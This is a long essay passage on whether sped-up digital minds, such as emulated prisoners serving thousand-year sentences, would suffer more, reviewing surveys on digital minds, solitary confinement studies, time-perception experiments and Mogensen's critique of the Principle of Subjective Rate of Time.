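For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about minds whose lives could go about as well or badly as a typical human's. The median participant gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle, a 20% chance that one would exist by 2030, and 50% by 2050.

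Participants thought brain simulations were the computer systems most likely to be capable of experience, with a median estimate of 88%, compared with 70% for machine-learning systems such as language models. But they gave brain simulations only a 15% chance of being the first digital minds, and machine-learning systems 50%. Caviola and Saad warn that people who take digital minds seriously were probably more likely to take part. This bias is more likely to affect the high overall figures than the gap between the two answers.

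If these forecasts are right, the first digital minds that anyone could speed up will not be copies of convicts. They may have no human original whose speed could be the baseline for k.

A minority view holds that digital copies would feel nothing. Arvan and Maley (2022), in *Panpsychism and AI Consciousness*, argue for this from panpsychism, the theory that the basic ingredients of the physical world have some primitive form of experience, and from the difference between analogue and digital representation. The mercury in a thermometer rises with the temperature, whereas a digital thermometer only changes the numerals it displays. Brains seem to be partly analogue, since neurons in the inner ear fire faster as a sound gets louder. Arvan and Maley think that if brains build experience by combining the basic ingredients in this graded way, a digital computer would leave them scrambled. In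 the John Templeton Foundation's *Can digital computers ever achieve consciousness?*, Arvan suggests that being a digital person would be like nothing, or like static on a television.

Their conclusion depends on panpsychism, which many philosophers reject. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defends a version of functionalism that requires a machine's own physical workings to have the same relevant organisation as a brain. Arvan allows that he and Maley may be wrong, and recommends treating digital beings that seem to have feelings as though they do. Even if they are right, they have not ruled out suffering on an analogue machine, and BrainScaleS-2 suggests that analogue machines could be very fast.

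### A world at the same speed

Running a virtual world at the prisoner's speed would avoid the isolation that Davies feared, and the brain may need such a world to work properly. Zanichelli and colleagues report an argument that brains need constant interaction with a body and an environment to stay stable, because people and animals deprived of sensation or movement lose some of their abilities. If so, the operator would also have to simulate a body, perhaps including its hormones, for the prisoner's whole sentence.

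At a speedup of k = 1,000,000, a prisoner might see one edition of a daily newspaper in a thousand subjective years. A large library, however, could supply the roughly 365,000 books the prisoner would need to read one every day for that long.

Companions are harder to provide than books, because other emulations would have to live through the years too. A guard who worked for 40 subjective years would cover only 4% of the 1,000-year sentence, so one post would need 25 guards in succession, each cut off from friends outside. The prison could instead make a thousand copies of a volunteer and have each stay for a year, but it would then have to release, merge or delete a thousand people.

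Other convicts could keep the prisoner company if enough of them were running at the same speed. A program that talked but felt nothing could be used instead, so that no one else would have to live through the sentence. To speak at an ordinary 150 words a minute to a prisoner sped up 1,000 times (k = 1,000), the program would have to produce 2,500 words every clock second. It is not known whether such a companion would relieve loneliness for long, especially once the prisoner knew what it was.

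### What isolation does to prisoners

An emulated prisoner kept alone would be in solitary confinement, which researchers have studied for decades without agreeing on how much damage it does. The psychologist Craig Haney interviewed 100 randomly chosen prisoners in the isolation unit at Pelican Bay, a high-security prison in California. In *Mental Health Issues in Long-Term Solitary and "Supermax" Confinement* (2003), he reported that 91% suffered from anxiety, 70% felt close to a breakdown and 41% had hallucinations. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of the men would have had the same symptoms in an ordinary prison.

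*Solitary Confinement and Risk of Self-Harm Among Jail Inmates* (Kaba et al., 2014) used medical records from 244,699 stays in New York City's jails. Only 7.3% of the stays included any solitary confinement, but those stays accounted for 53.3% of the acts of self-harm. After the researchers adjusted for serious mental illness, age, length of stay and other differences, inmates who had been in solitary were still about 6.9 times as likely to harm themselves.

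Jails often put people in solitary for breaking rules or fighting, and those people may be more likely to hurt themselves anywhere. Adjusting for a recorded diagnosis removes only part of that difference. Some inmates also hurt themselves to get out of solitary, which shows how badly they wanted to leave but not that isolation had made them mentally ill.

Following the same people over time avoids some of these problems. In the *One Year Longitudinal Study of the Psychological Effects of Administrative Segregation* (2010), O'Keefe and colleagues repeatedly tested 247 men in Colorado over a year, comparing men in isolation with others in the general prison population or a psychiatric prison. All the groups tended to improve slightly at first and then stay about the same, although the researchers had expected the isolated men to get worse.

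Haney objected that many of the isolated men had already spent time in punishment cells before the first test, so some of the harm may have come too early for the study to detect. Some men in the comparison groups also spent time in isolation during the year, which would make the groups look more alike.

A Canadian study by Zinger, Wichmann and Andrews, *The Psychological Effects of 60 Days in Administrative Segregation* (2001), also found no general decline. But only 60 of the 136 prisoners who began the study remained after 60 days, and those who coped worst may have left.

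With emulations, researchers could remove the selection problem by running two copies of the same prisoner, one alone and one with others. The experiment would be cruel if the copies were conscious.

The studies justify serious concern about isolation, particularly for people who are already mentally ill, but they do not show that everyone breaks down. Albert Woodfox spent more than 40 years in solitary confinement in Louisiana and later wrote a memoir. He had books and letters, and could talk to other prisoners through the bars. An emulation alone in an empty room would have none of these, and his confinement lasted less than 5% of a thousand years.

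### Memory and mental ageing

An emulation need not grow frail, because the operator could leave tissue ageing out of the model. Its mind would still change as it learned. Nobody knows what several centuries of experience would do to a human mind, since the oldest person on record lived only 122 years.

Over centuries, an emulated mind might have more trouble with interference between memories than with storage space. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that people gain about a billion bits of lasting memory by the age of 70. At that rate, a thousand years would add about 14 billion bits, or less than two gigabytes. The human neocortex has an estimated 164 trillion synapses, more than enough even if each stored a single bit. But brains store different memories in overlapping sets of synapses, so new learning can disturb old memories long before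 the space runs out. After 800 years, a prisoner might remember the last few decades well but barely remember the trial.

Simpler models would have the opposite problem, because the examples that Zanichelli and colleagues use to estimate computing needs leave out the lasting changes in synapses that brains use to learn. Emulations built that way could not form new memories, so a prisoner could experience a thousand years without ever knowing that more than a few moments had passed.

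Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* that minds grow less flexible with subjective age, even if their hardware never wears out. He compares them to large computer programs, which become harder to change as programmers keep adapting them to new tasks. He expects an emulation to work for perhaps a century or two of subjective time before younger minds outcompete it, after which it could retire and run more slowly.

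The comparison between brains and software is suggestive, but programs get messy partly because hurried people patch them, and brains change in other ways. Older people tend to be slower at unfamiliar problems, but their brain tissue has aged too, so it is hard to know how much of the slowing comes from experience. Hanson is also talking about competitiveness at work, and a mind too inflexible to learn a new trade could still enjoy a conversation or dread the next day.

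If Hanson is right, a prisoner is most likely to reform in the first century or so, while the mind can still change. After that, the sentence would mostly punish someone who could no longer learn much from it.

### Whether the offender would still be there

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in a person's survival is psychological connection: the memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits that carry over from one time to another. He thought that a convict with weaker connections to himself at the time of the crime might deserve less punishment, and one with very weak connections might deserve none. In his example, a 90-year-old man who deserved a Nobel Peace Prize confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at 20. Parfit suggests that the man may no longer deserve to be punished.

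Suppose, purely for illustration, that a prisoner loses 2% of the remaining connections each year. Half are gone after 34 years, and 87% after a century. By year 600, about five in a million remain. If the punishment deserved in each year falls in proportion, the total over T years is

50 × (1 − e^(−T/50))

where the rate is rounded slightly. However long the sentence, the total never exceeds 50 years' worth. Almost all of it falls within the first two centuries, and by then the prisoner has 800 years left to serve.

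The 2% figure is invented, and real psychological connections would not disappear at a steady rate. A cruel streak might last for centuries, or prison might make it worse. Many retributivists would also reject the calculation, because they think a person who did wrong stays guilty for as long as they exist, just as a debtor who forgets a loan still owes the money. That reply works best if the person in year 600 is clearly the same person who did wrong. Parfit's theory challenges that assumption, and the fact that the same file is still running does not settle the question.

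### Resets and edits

Restoring the prisoner from a saved copy would prevent madness and drift, stop the prisoner from getting used to prison, and keep the memory of the crime fresh. But if the operator did this every year, no copy would experience more than one year of a thousand-year sentence. The copy running in year 400 would remember nothing of the previous 399.

The operator could get the same result by starting a thousand copies at once and running each for a year at human speed. Each copy would have the same kind of year as in the sequence and would remember none of the others' years. Few people would say that one offender had served a thousand-year sentence, and running the copies one after another doesn't seem to change that.

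Smaller edits would interrupt the prisoner's life less. The operator might correct computing errors, which seems no more objectionable than treating an illness, or make the brain as adaptable as it was at 25. Clearing out dull memories might prevent overload, though it would also remove much of what the prisoner had lived through. If the years must accumulate in the prisoner's mind for the sentence to count, the operator can delete only so much.

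An operator might also try to preserve the prisoner's guilt by keeping the memory of the murder vivid and blocking any change in the traits that led to it. The prisoner in year 600 would then resemble the murderer closely enough to meet Parfit's standard, but only because the operator had prevented the prisoner from becoming a better person, so a court could hardly blame the prisoner for failing to change.

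## What experiments show about felt time and pain

People who argue about sped-up suffering use evidence from living brains because nobody can ask an emulation what a sped-up year was like. They cite experiments in which volunteers fell from a tower, students held a hand in cold water, and birds learned to tell a flickering lamp from a steady one. Most of these experiments deal with intervals of a few seconds or less, and none was designed to study punishment.

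### A fall of two and a half seconds

People who survive car crashes often say that everything happened in slow motion. If their whole brain had sped up, they should also have been able to see things that normally happen too fast to see. Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007), in *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?*, tested this by dropping volunteers backwards from an amusement park tower into a net 31 metres below, a fall of 2.49 seconds.

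Each volunteer wore a wrist display that alternated between a number and its negative image. People can read the number when the images alternate slowly, but at higher speeds the images merge into a uniform glow. The researchers found the speed at which each volunteer could no longer read the number, then set the display slightly faster for the fall. If the volunteers' vision had sped up by 36%, they should have read about 79% of the digits correctly. They did much worse, and no better than people who took the same test on the ground.

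The 36% figure is the difference between two estimates that seven volunteers made with a stopwatch. They first watched someone else fall, then pictured that fall and timed it, averaging 2.17 seconds. After their own fall, they timed it from memory and averaged 2.96 seconds. The first estimate was 13% shorter than the real fall and the second 19% longer. Everyone made the estimates in the same order, so practice may explain part of the change. Stetson and colleagues suggest that fear leaves richer memories, which make the event seem longer in hindsight.

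An emulation at k = 1,000, watching the same display through a fast enough camera, would have had more than 41 subjective minutes to read it. The volunteers showed no sign of even a small speed-up, though the test was rough. Kobayashi and Ichikawa (2023), in *Emotional response evoked by viewing facial expression pictures leads to higher temporal resolution*, object that the display moved and that each person had only one try.

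In their own laboratory experiment, students looked at a colour photograph of a face, which sometimes turned almost grey for a few hundredths of a second, and said whether they had noticed the change. They could detect slightly shorter changes when the face was angry, afraid or joyful than when it was neutral. Turning the photographs upside down, which weakens their emotional effect, removed this advantage. Emotion may therefore sharpen vision, but judging by the ranges the researchers report, it shortened the detection threshold of about 30 milliseconds by only one or two. Joy helped as much as fear, so the effect is not specific to suffering.

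Neither experiment measured how fast people were thinking. In a classic set of interviews that Mogensen cites, most survivors said their thoughts had sped up, and perhaps thinking can speed up without vision improving.

Fear does not reliably lengthen felt time. *The mind's clock in sport*, a review of research on athletes, reports that novice skydivers remembered the jump as longer the more afraid they were, and as shorter the more excited they were. The title of another study, *Anxiety makes time pass quicker while fear has no effect*, gives its main result. If anxiety also has this effect outside the laboratory, the coming years may seem to pass faster to a prisoner who dreads them.

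### A hand in cold water

Pain seems to make time feel slightly longer. In *Pain dilates time perception*, Rey, Michael and colleagues (2017) taught students to recognise a short flash of a grey square (250 milliseconds) and a long one (750 milliseconds). The students then sorted flashes of many lengths into "rather short" and "rather long" while holding a hand in water that was either at room temperature or at 12 °C, which hurts after a while.

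With a hand in the milder water, the 38 students in the analysis were equally likely to call a flash short or long when it lasted about 505 milliseconds. With a hand in the cold water, that duration fell to 482 milliseconds. Flashes therefore seemed about 5% longer to people in pain, and the shift tended to be bigger for students whom the cold water hurt more. If the same percentage applied to longer periods, which nobody has shown, an hour of pain would seem like 63 minutes.

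The students were timing a square on a screen, so the experiment does not measure how long the pain itself felt. The result also has several possible explanations. Pain is arousing, and in many theories arousal speeds up an internal clock that counts off pulses. Pain also draws attention to the body, and time often drags for people who attend to themselves or to the time. Either effect could change how long the square seemed to last while the rest of the mind ran at its usual speed.

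Pain may distort felt time only while it lasts. In *The effect of pain on reference memory for duration*, Piovesan, Mirams and colleagues (2021) had volunteers learn the length of a short tone while a metal plate on the forearm was either painfully hot or just warm. The volunteers then had to pick out tones of the same length, in some sessions after listening to an audiobook for 15 minutes. They were about as accurate whether or not they had been in pain while learning, and a second experiment with stronger pain gave the same result. These experiments tested memory for a tone of less than a second over 15 minutes, so they are not evidence of how a prisoner would remember a decade of pain.

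Beliefs about time can also affect pain. Rey and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which volunteers rated pain of the same length as less intense when it was made to seem shorter. They also cite research in which children coped better with a painful procedure when someone told them how much time was left. The operator of a virtual prison could use either finding to make pain milder or sharper without changing k, for example by misleading prisoners about the time with a cell clock that runs fast or slow.

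### Whether time flies or drags

Asking people how fast time is passing comes closer to measuring felt duration than asking them to sort flashes. In Droit-Volet and Wearden's *Passage of Time Judgments Are Not Duration Judgments* (2016), 14 students and 13 people in their late sixties or early seventies carried smartphones that alerted them eight times a day for five days. At each alert, they estimated the lengths of a few sounds and made other sounds last for a given time. They then rated how fast time was passing compared with the clock, from 1 (much slower) to 7 (much faster), and reported their mood and how absorbed they were in what they were doing.

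Time seemed to pass faster when people were happy or absorbed and slower when they were sad. For each extra point of happiness on a seven-point scale, the students rated time as passing about a quarter of a point faster. But these speed ratings did not predict how long people thought the sounds lasted, so someone who felt that time was dragging would judge a one-second tone to be about as long as they would on a better day.

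All the sounds lasted less than two seconds, whereas an afternoon that drags lasts for hours, so the two questions may have been about different things. A later experiment supports this. Mogensen reports that it found no connection for sounds of up to half a minute but did find one for longer periods. The separation also appears in depression. Droit-Volet and Wearden quote a description of the illness in which a day feels like a year, yet a meta-analysis found that people with depression judge the lengths of sounds and flashes about as well as anyone else.

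Boredom produced a similar split in *Effect of task nature during short digital deprivation on time perception*, in which three groups of people waited for several minutes. The most bored group felt time pass more slowly than the others did, but the groups' estimates of how long they had waited did not differ reliably. All three groups underestimated the wait.

*State-Dependent Distortions of Short-Range Internal Timing*, a review of research on stress and several illnesses, attributes much of the apparent disagreement between studies to researchers treating these two measures as one. Another weakness of the ratings is that people may infer how fast time passed instead of feeling it. Someone who looks up from a novel and finds it is midnight may say that time flew, even though nothing felt fast while they were reading.

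This kind of rating would not detect a speed-up, because an emulation whose virtual world was sped up equally would choose the middle of the scale.

### Drugs and confinement

Psychedelics have small and inconsistent measured effects on time perception, despite their reputation for stopping time. Wittmann and colleagues found in 2007 that people who had taken psilocybin had trouble reproducing intervals longer than about two and a half seconds, and tended to make them too short. In *The Effects of Microdose LSD on Time Perception* (2019), Yanakieva and colleagues gave older adults very small doses of LSD and found that they made intervals of two seconds or more too long. These tasks test how well someone can reproduce an interval, which may have little to do with the eternity that people on a full dose describe.

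Evidence from prisons consists mostly of interviews. *Time and the Prison Experience* draws on 90 interviews with prisoners aged 50 and over in eight prisons, and describes how time outside became more real to them as they neared a move from a closed to an open prison. Scientific American's *Did Time Tick Slower for a Woman Who Spent 500 Days Alone in a Cave?* contrasts Flamini, a volunteer who lost track of time underground and was free to leave, with prisoners, who often say they monitor time obsessively.

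Pandemic lockdowns were much milder than prison, but they let researchers survey many confined people. In *Distortions to the passage of time during England's second national lockdown*, 35% of respondents said that the day was passing more slowly than normal and 39% said that it was passing faster. In *The passage of time in Iraq during the covid-19 pandemic*, most respondents said that days and weeks had slowed down, and 62% said that 11 months of restrictions had felt longer than 11 months. So confinement does not slow time for everyone, and if a prison relied on monotony to slow it, as Roache suggested, many inmates' days might still pass quickly.

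### Faster eyes

Some animals can see changes that are too quick for humans. Researchers measure this by finding the rate at which a flickering light starts to look steady, called the critical flicker-fusion frequency. Writers on animal welfare sometimes treat a higher rate as a sign that an animal experiences more in each second.

For *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds* (2016), Boström, Dimitrova and colleagues caught wild birds in Sweden and trained them to tell a flickering lamp from one that looked steady. They then raised the flicker rate until the birds could no longer tell the lamps apart. Eight pied flycatchers could detect flicker at up to 138 flashes a second on average, and the best reached 146. Fast vision is useful to these birds because they catch insects in flight.

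| Animal | Flashes per second at which flicker disappears |
|---|---|
| Snails, various species | 1 to 15 |
| Humans, 88 young adults | 50 on average, from 34 to 61 |
| Chicken | About 90 |
| Green weaver ant | 132 |
| Pied flycatcher | 138 on average, up to 146 |
| Honeybees, dragonflies and flies | 200 to 350 |

The human figures come from *The speed of sight* (Haarlem, O'Connell and colleagues, 2024), a study of people aged 18 to 35. The range for bees, dragonflies and flies comes from Mogensen. The snail figures come from *Critical flicker fusion frequency*, a review of the method's pitfalls, and the ant figure comes from *Physiological properties of the visual system in the Green Weaver ant*.

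Mogensen gives a human figure of about 60. The review of pitfalls puts the typical adult at 35 to 40, but reports published values from 10 to 90. Much of this variation comes from the equipment, because the result depends on the brightness, colour and size of the light.

That dependence is a problem for converting flicker rates into amounts of experience. The weaver ants could follow faster flicker in brighter light, but nobody supposes that brighter light makes an ant's day feel longer. If flicker fusion measured subjective time, the person who could follow the fastest flicker in the Irish study by Haarlem and colleagues would also experience nearly 1.8 times as much per hour as the person with the lowest limit. The two would presumably notice a difference that large when talking to each other.

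People still readily infer how time feels to an animal from how fast it sees. *Disturbances in time perception in patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder* says a fly can distinguish about 120 flashes a second and infers that it perceives human movements as greatly slowed down. The rate shows only that the fly's visual system can separate events that would blur together for us. It does not show how fast the fly does anything else, or how long an injury hurts it, if it hurts at all.

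### Whether experience comes in frames

If experience came in separate frames, like a film, researchers might be able to count them, and a mind with more frames per second might live through more. Some experiments suggest that vision works in steps. In *Feature integration within discrete time windows* (Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog, 2019), people watched lines spread outwards from the middle of a screen. One line had a small sideways break, and viewers then saw the same break in the other lines, which were straight. If two lines had breaks, viewers saw only the combined result and could not report the breaks separately. Two breaks in opposite directions cancelled out. Breaks could combine over as much as 450 milliseconds, depending on the viewer.

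Mogensen describes a follow-up with three breaks, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds. The first two cancelled each other out, but the third did not combine with the second, although only 160 milliseconds separated them. The brain therefore seems to collect information for a while, settle on a result and start again. If it were continuously blending the last 450 milliseconds, the second and third breaks should have combined too. Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2024), in *Temporal windows of unconscious processing cannot easily be disrupted*, found that flashing another object partway through did not end this collecting period early.

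As the paper's title indicates, these windows are periods of unconscious processing that come before people see anything. A longer or shorter window might change when a person becomes aware of the lines without changing how long the experience lasts.

Other researchers look for the frames in alpha waves, a rhythm of about 8 to 12 cycles a second that is strongest at the back of the head. In *Modulation of Individual Alpha Frequency with tACS shifts Time Perception* (2020), Mioni, Shelp and colleagues tried to change this rhythm by passing a weak alternating current through the scalp. Their 18 volunteers first learned to recognise how long a grey circle stayed on a screen for 600 milliseconds, then judged whether other circles lasted as long. The current ran at each person's own alpha frequency, or at two cycles a second above or below it.

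The faster the current, the longer the circles seemed to last. But only the fastest and slowest settings differed reliably from each other, and the experiment had no sham condition in which volunteers wore the electrodes without receiving the current. The researchers recorded brain waves on a different day, so they could not confirm that the current changed anyone's rhythm. *Binding Mechanisms in Visual Perception and Their Link With Neural Oscillations*, a review of such experiments, mentions an experiment that did check, in which the current shifted the rhythm in only 6 of 12 people.

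Mokhtarinejad, Tavakoli and Ghaderi (2024), in *Exploring the correlation and causation between alpha oscillations and one-second time perception*, ran a similar test on 24 people with a sham condition and found no significant effect. This was not an exact repeat, because the volunteers compared how long a white disc appeared with their everyday idea of one second and had not practised with a standard, but it is still a reason to be cautious about the earlier result. Even if felt time followed alpha waves exactly, speeding the waves up from 8.4 to 12.4 cycles a second would lengthen felt time by less than half.

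It is also unclear which process would count as a frame. A window of 450 milliseconds would give about two frames a second, alpha waves about ten, and flicker fusion about fifty. All three may be real features of vision, but anyone comparing the amount of experience in two minds by counting frames would first have to explain which one to count and why.

### What patients remember

Some of the most famous experiments on pain and time seem to suggest that how long pain lasts hardly matters. In the 1990s, the physician Donald Redelmeier and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked 154 patients to rate their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. The examinations lasted from four minutes to more than an hour. Afterwards, the patients' ratings of their total pain depended mostly on how bad it was at its worst and in the last three minutes. Patients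 who had long examinations did not remember much more pain than those who had short ones.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman published a trial of 682 colonoscopy patients in 2003. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the tube in place for up to three extra minutes at the end. This was uncomfortable but hurt less than the earlier part of the examination. These patients rated the whole examination as slightly less unpleasant, at 4.4 out of 10 compared with 4.9, even though it lasted longer.

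In an earlier experiment by Kahneman and others, students put a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree, which still hurt, but less. When the students had to choose which trial to repeat, 69% picked the longer one.

The extra 30 seconds still did harm. The longer trial contained everything in the shorter one plus half a minute of further pain, and the students said that it hurt while it was happening. They misremembered the trial as a whole. Operating without an anaesthetic would not be acceptable even if a drug erased every memory of the operation, or if the patient forgot only how long it took.

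The longest of these examinations lasted little more than an hour, so they are also weak evidence about years of confinement, in which people lose much besides comfort. But they do show that how people rate an experience afterwards is a poor guide to how much they went through. A prisoner released after living through a thousand years might rate them no worse than another prisoner rates ten. An operator could improve the rating by adding a mildly unpleasant final month to the sentence.

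### When the whole brain changes speed

The changes in these experiments are small compared with what an operator could do to an emulation. People remembered a frightening fall as lasting about a third longer than it did, and pain made a flash seem about a twentieth longer. Fitting a thousand-year sentence into a day would require a factor of 365,000. Cold water, emotional faces and electric currents affected attention, arousal or vision, but none of them sped up a person's perception, thought, memory and pain all at once, as speeding up an emulation would.

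A fever may be the closest a living person comes to having a sped-up brain, because warmth speeds up chemical reactions throughout the brain. Rey and colleagues include body temperature among the things that can stretch subjective time. In the 1930s, the physiologist Hudson Hoagland noticed that his wife, who had the flu, counted out seconds faster as her temperature rose. But people can survive a rise of only a few degrees, and a high fever also causes confusion. Her faster counting also doesn't show whether she experienced more in each minute or whether her headache felt worse as a result.

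## Whether pain is worse for a mind that runs faster

Suppose an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a brain has toothache for one minute by an ordinary clock. By a clock in its virtual world, the toothache lasts nearly 17 hours. Experiments on flicker or falling cannot settle whether this is as bad as a minute of toothache for an ordinary person or as bad as 17 hours of it, because people who agree on all the physical facts can still disagree about how bad it is. Many writers have simply assumed that it is as bad as 17 hours.

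### The Principle of Subjective Rate of Time

Bostrom and Yudkowsky call this assumption the Principle of Subjective Rate of Time. It covers cases where the duration of an experience has "basic normative significance", meaning that it matters in itself and not only because of its consequences, such as a missed train. In those cases, they write, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". For an emulation, subjective duration is k times the clock time, whether or not time seems to drag.

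They state the principle without arguing for it, but they mention that it would help decide whom to treat first when a fast AI and a human are both in pain. The AI goes through more pain for every second that help is delayed. At k = 1,000, it experiences nearly three hours of pain during a ten-second delay. According to the principle, a doctor who can treat only one patient at a time should start with the AI, other things being equal.

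Bostrom (2006) used the same measure for desires in *Desire, time and ethical weight*. A desire carries more weight the longer someone has had it in subjective time, and a desire that someone has only while unconscious carries none. In a mailing-list post, Bostrom argued that if an upload's desires still counted while it was switched off, it could gain a right to whatever it wanted by having itself suspended for long enough. This is a good reason to ignore time in which nobody experiences anything, but people who measure pain by clock time can ignore that time too. They can still count a slow run, because somebody is conscious during it.

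In a 2021 paper on digital minds, Carl Shulman and Bostrom relied on the idea that subjective time is what counts. Mogensen reports that they argued digital minds might one day account for the vast majority of all welfare, partly because fast hardware would let them experience so much in a given time.

Researchers have applied similar reasoning to animals. Rethink Priorities (2020), a research organisation, estimated that songbirds and honeybees have 2 to 10 times as many subjective moments per second as humans, so their pain probably adds up to more suffering per second. In *The Subjective Experience of Time*, Schukraft (2020) estimated about a 70% chance that animals differ in this way and that the difference matters morally.

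Schukraft argued that the duration of pain should perhaps be treated like its intensity. If the same electric shock hurts one person more than another, how much it hurts matters, not the voltage. In the forum post *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen replies with the example of a hot stove. How long the burning feeling lasts afterwards matters more than how long your hand touches the stove, but you can time the feeling with an ordinary clock. The analogy therefore supports measuring the pain instead of its cause, but does not show whether to measure its duration in clock time or subjective time.

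### Simone's life at different speeds

The strongest argument for the principle uses the case of Simone, whose recorded brain activity people replay at different speeds after her death. If she lived for 80 years and one run takes an hour, k is about 700,000. A migraine that lasted six hours in her biological life takes about three hundredths of a second in this run. At every speed, Simone lies in a dark room wishing the migraine would stop, and afterwards she tells her friends exactly the same things about it. Yet if clock time is the right measure, the migraine in this run is only one 700,000th as bad as the original.

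Mogensen divides the argument into two claims. The first is that the part of Simone's welfare that depends only on how her life feels is the same in every run. The second is that the best explanation is that felt duration determines how much each pain or pleasure counts, since clock time varies between runs while her life always feels the same. Mogensen grants that the second claim is plausible if the first is true, but finds no good reason to believe the first. People defend the first claim on the grounds either that Simone cannot tell the runs apart or that the computer performs the same computation each time.

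### Matching the moments

For the runs to be indistinguishable to Simone, they must do more than leave her with the same memories. Mogensen compares six minutes of pain with one minute of pain plus a false memory of five earlier minutes of pain. Nobody could tell these apart in the final minute, but the six minutes of pain are clearly worse. A fair comparison has to cover both experiences in full, which requires deciding which moments of one correspond to which moments of the other.

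If we match moments in the two runs by clock time, they are easy to tell apart. Ten minutes after the start, Simone is 13 in the one-hour run and a newborn in the run at normal speed. If we instead match moments by Simone's age, the runs become indistinguishable, but we have then assumed that clock time is irrelevant, which is what the argument was supposed to show. Mogensen admits that matching by the clock equally begs the question, because it assumes that clock time matters.

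A more neutral rule would count two experiences as indistinguishable if there is any one-to-one way of pairing their moments so that the person could not tell the paired moments apart. Mogensen tests this rule on a very simple mind that feels a steady pain for exactly one second and has no memory beyond a few milliseconds. In a second case, the same mind feels the same steady pain for two seconds. Pair each moment t of the shorter pain with the moment

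f(t) = 2t

of the longer one, so that a quarter of a second goes with half a second, and the end goes with the end. Every moment has a partner that feels exactly like it, so by the neutral rule the two pains are indistinguishable. But the two-second pain is surely worse. If indistinguishable pains can differ in how bad they are, Simone's inability to tell her runs apart does not show that they are equally good or bad for her.

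A reader of Mogensen's forum post suspected that the argument was a trick, because you can also pair every number between 0 and 1 with a number between 0 and 2, and nobody concludes that the two ranges are the same. The reply was that the paired moments must also be indistinguishable, as two moments of a steady pain are but the numbers 0.3 and 0.6 are not.

The example refutes the neutral rule, but it is a weaker objection to the claim about Simone. If the simple mind runs on a computer at a fixed speed, two seconds of pain take twice as many computing steps as one second. The longer pain then lasts twice as long subjectively, and a defender of the principle can agree that it is worse. Simone's migraine takes the same number of steps in every run. A rule that compared runs step by step would therefore distinguish the one-second pain from the two-second pain but still treat all of Simone's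 runs alike.

The example counts against subjective time only if the two-second pain is the one-second pain run at half speed, and in that case that pain is no longer obviously worse. Still, anyone who matches the two runs step by step needs a reason to think that steps are what matter.

### What a Turing machine leaves out

The other defence of the claim about Simone is meant to supply that reason. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. Mathematicians describe its computation as a series of configurations, each of which determines the next, without specifying how long each one lasts. If a mind is this kind of computation, running it more slowly doesn't change the computation, so it seems the slower run must be just as good or bad for the person.

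Mogensen objects that this treats a gap in the model as a fact about the mind. Critics of computational theories have long complained that they leave out the time thinking takes. Defenders answer that researchers can add how long the brain takes over each operation. Both sides therefore accept that the model is incomplete without timing. Its omission of timing does not show that speed makes no difference to the mind, just as a score with no tempo marking does not show that the music sounds the same at any speed.

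One commenter on an online forum thought the argument could be made without Turing machines. The commenter compared two identical brains that go through the same physical events, except that everything happens twice as fast in one of them, and thought any plausible theory would give the two experiences the same value. But Mogensen's objection applies here too, because a theory based only on the events in a brain, and not on how long they take, also leaves out time. The commenter asked what such a theory fails to explain about consciousness, and the only answer was that experience unfolds in time.

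That answer is weak, though the objection behind it is sound within limits. A better argument for subjective time is that every cause and effect within Simone's mind is the same at every speed, including everything that leads her to think or say something about her pain. If a slow migraine is worse, it is worse in a way that she could never notice, remember or mention. Mogensen accepts that it is natural to judge how well a life goes from the person's own perspective, so this result is awkward for anyone who measures pain by the clock. It does not refute the clock view, because the simple mind with almost no memory could not notice its extra second of pain either.

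Mogensen measures how long a pain lasts using an ideal clock that travels with the sufferer. Under relativity, observers who are moving relative to each other can disagree about the pain's duration, but they all agree on this clock's reading. For an emulation, this is a clock beside the computer.

### Pauses between steps

Another forum commenter argued that Simone's runs might be equal even if clock time is the right measure. A computer chip works in ticks, and raising its clock rate shortens the wait before the next tick without making signals travel faster through the chip. The commenter thought this waiting matters no more than a period of unconsciousness.

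For example, suppose signals take 0.2 nanoseconds to pass through the chip, which then waits 0.8 nanoseconds before the next tick. A run with this wait takes five times as long as a run without it, but the chip is active for the same total time in both. If the emulation is conscious only while the chip is active, both runs contain the same number of seconds of pain.

This works only for modest changes in speed. The operator in the example could raise the speed fivefold by removing the waits, but a millionfold speed-up would need faster components or many chips working at once, and either would shorten the activity itself. The emulation might also stay conscious while the chip waits, because the chip holds its values between ticks, much as a screen holds its picture until the next refresh. Perhaps the emulation would go on feeling whatever it felt at the last tick.

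### What makes time feel slow

The other part of Mogensen's case concerns felt duration. If it matters how long a pain feels, the consequences extend beyond computers. In *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020), the blogger Vacchablogga compares five minutes of pain with ten minutes of the same pain during which time seems to pass twice as fast, and asks whether the ten minutes are worse. Time tends to seem slower in pain and faster in enjoyment, so felt duration could also explain why some philosophers think an hour of intense suffering outweighs an hour of equally intense happiness.

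To decide whether felt duration matters, Mogensen first asks what the feeling of slow time consists of. The philosophers Ian Phillips and Valtteri Arstila think it comes from being aware that our thoughts are moving fast compared with events around us. For example, when a driver's steering fails and their mind races, the skid seems slow. Phillips thinks we are directly aware of our thoughts in such cases, while Arstila thinks we notice the change indirectly, from how quickly we can shift our attention or start a new action.

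Two people might have the same toothache, at the same intensity, for one clock minute, while only one of them has racing thoughts. Those thoughts might make the toothache worse by drawing attention to it or prompting fears of what the dentist will find, but they would do so by making it more intense. Mogensen sees no reason why the speed of the thoughts should in itself make the pain worse.

A description of pain as nerve cells firing doesn't move us either, yet nobody concludes from this that pain is unimportant. Mogensen replies to this objection that we know from experience what pain is like, so a description of its causes doesn't make us doubt that it is bad. We have a much weaker grasp of what it is for time to feel slow. If the best account of that feeling describes something trivial, we may have been wrong to care about it.

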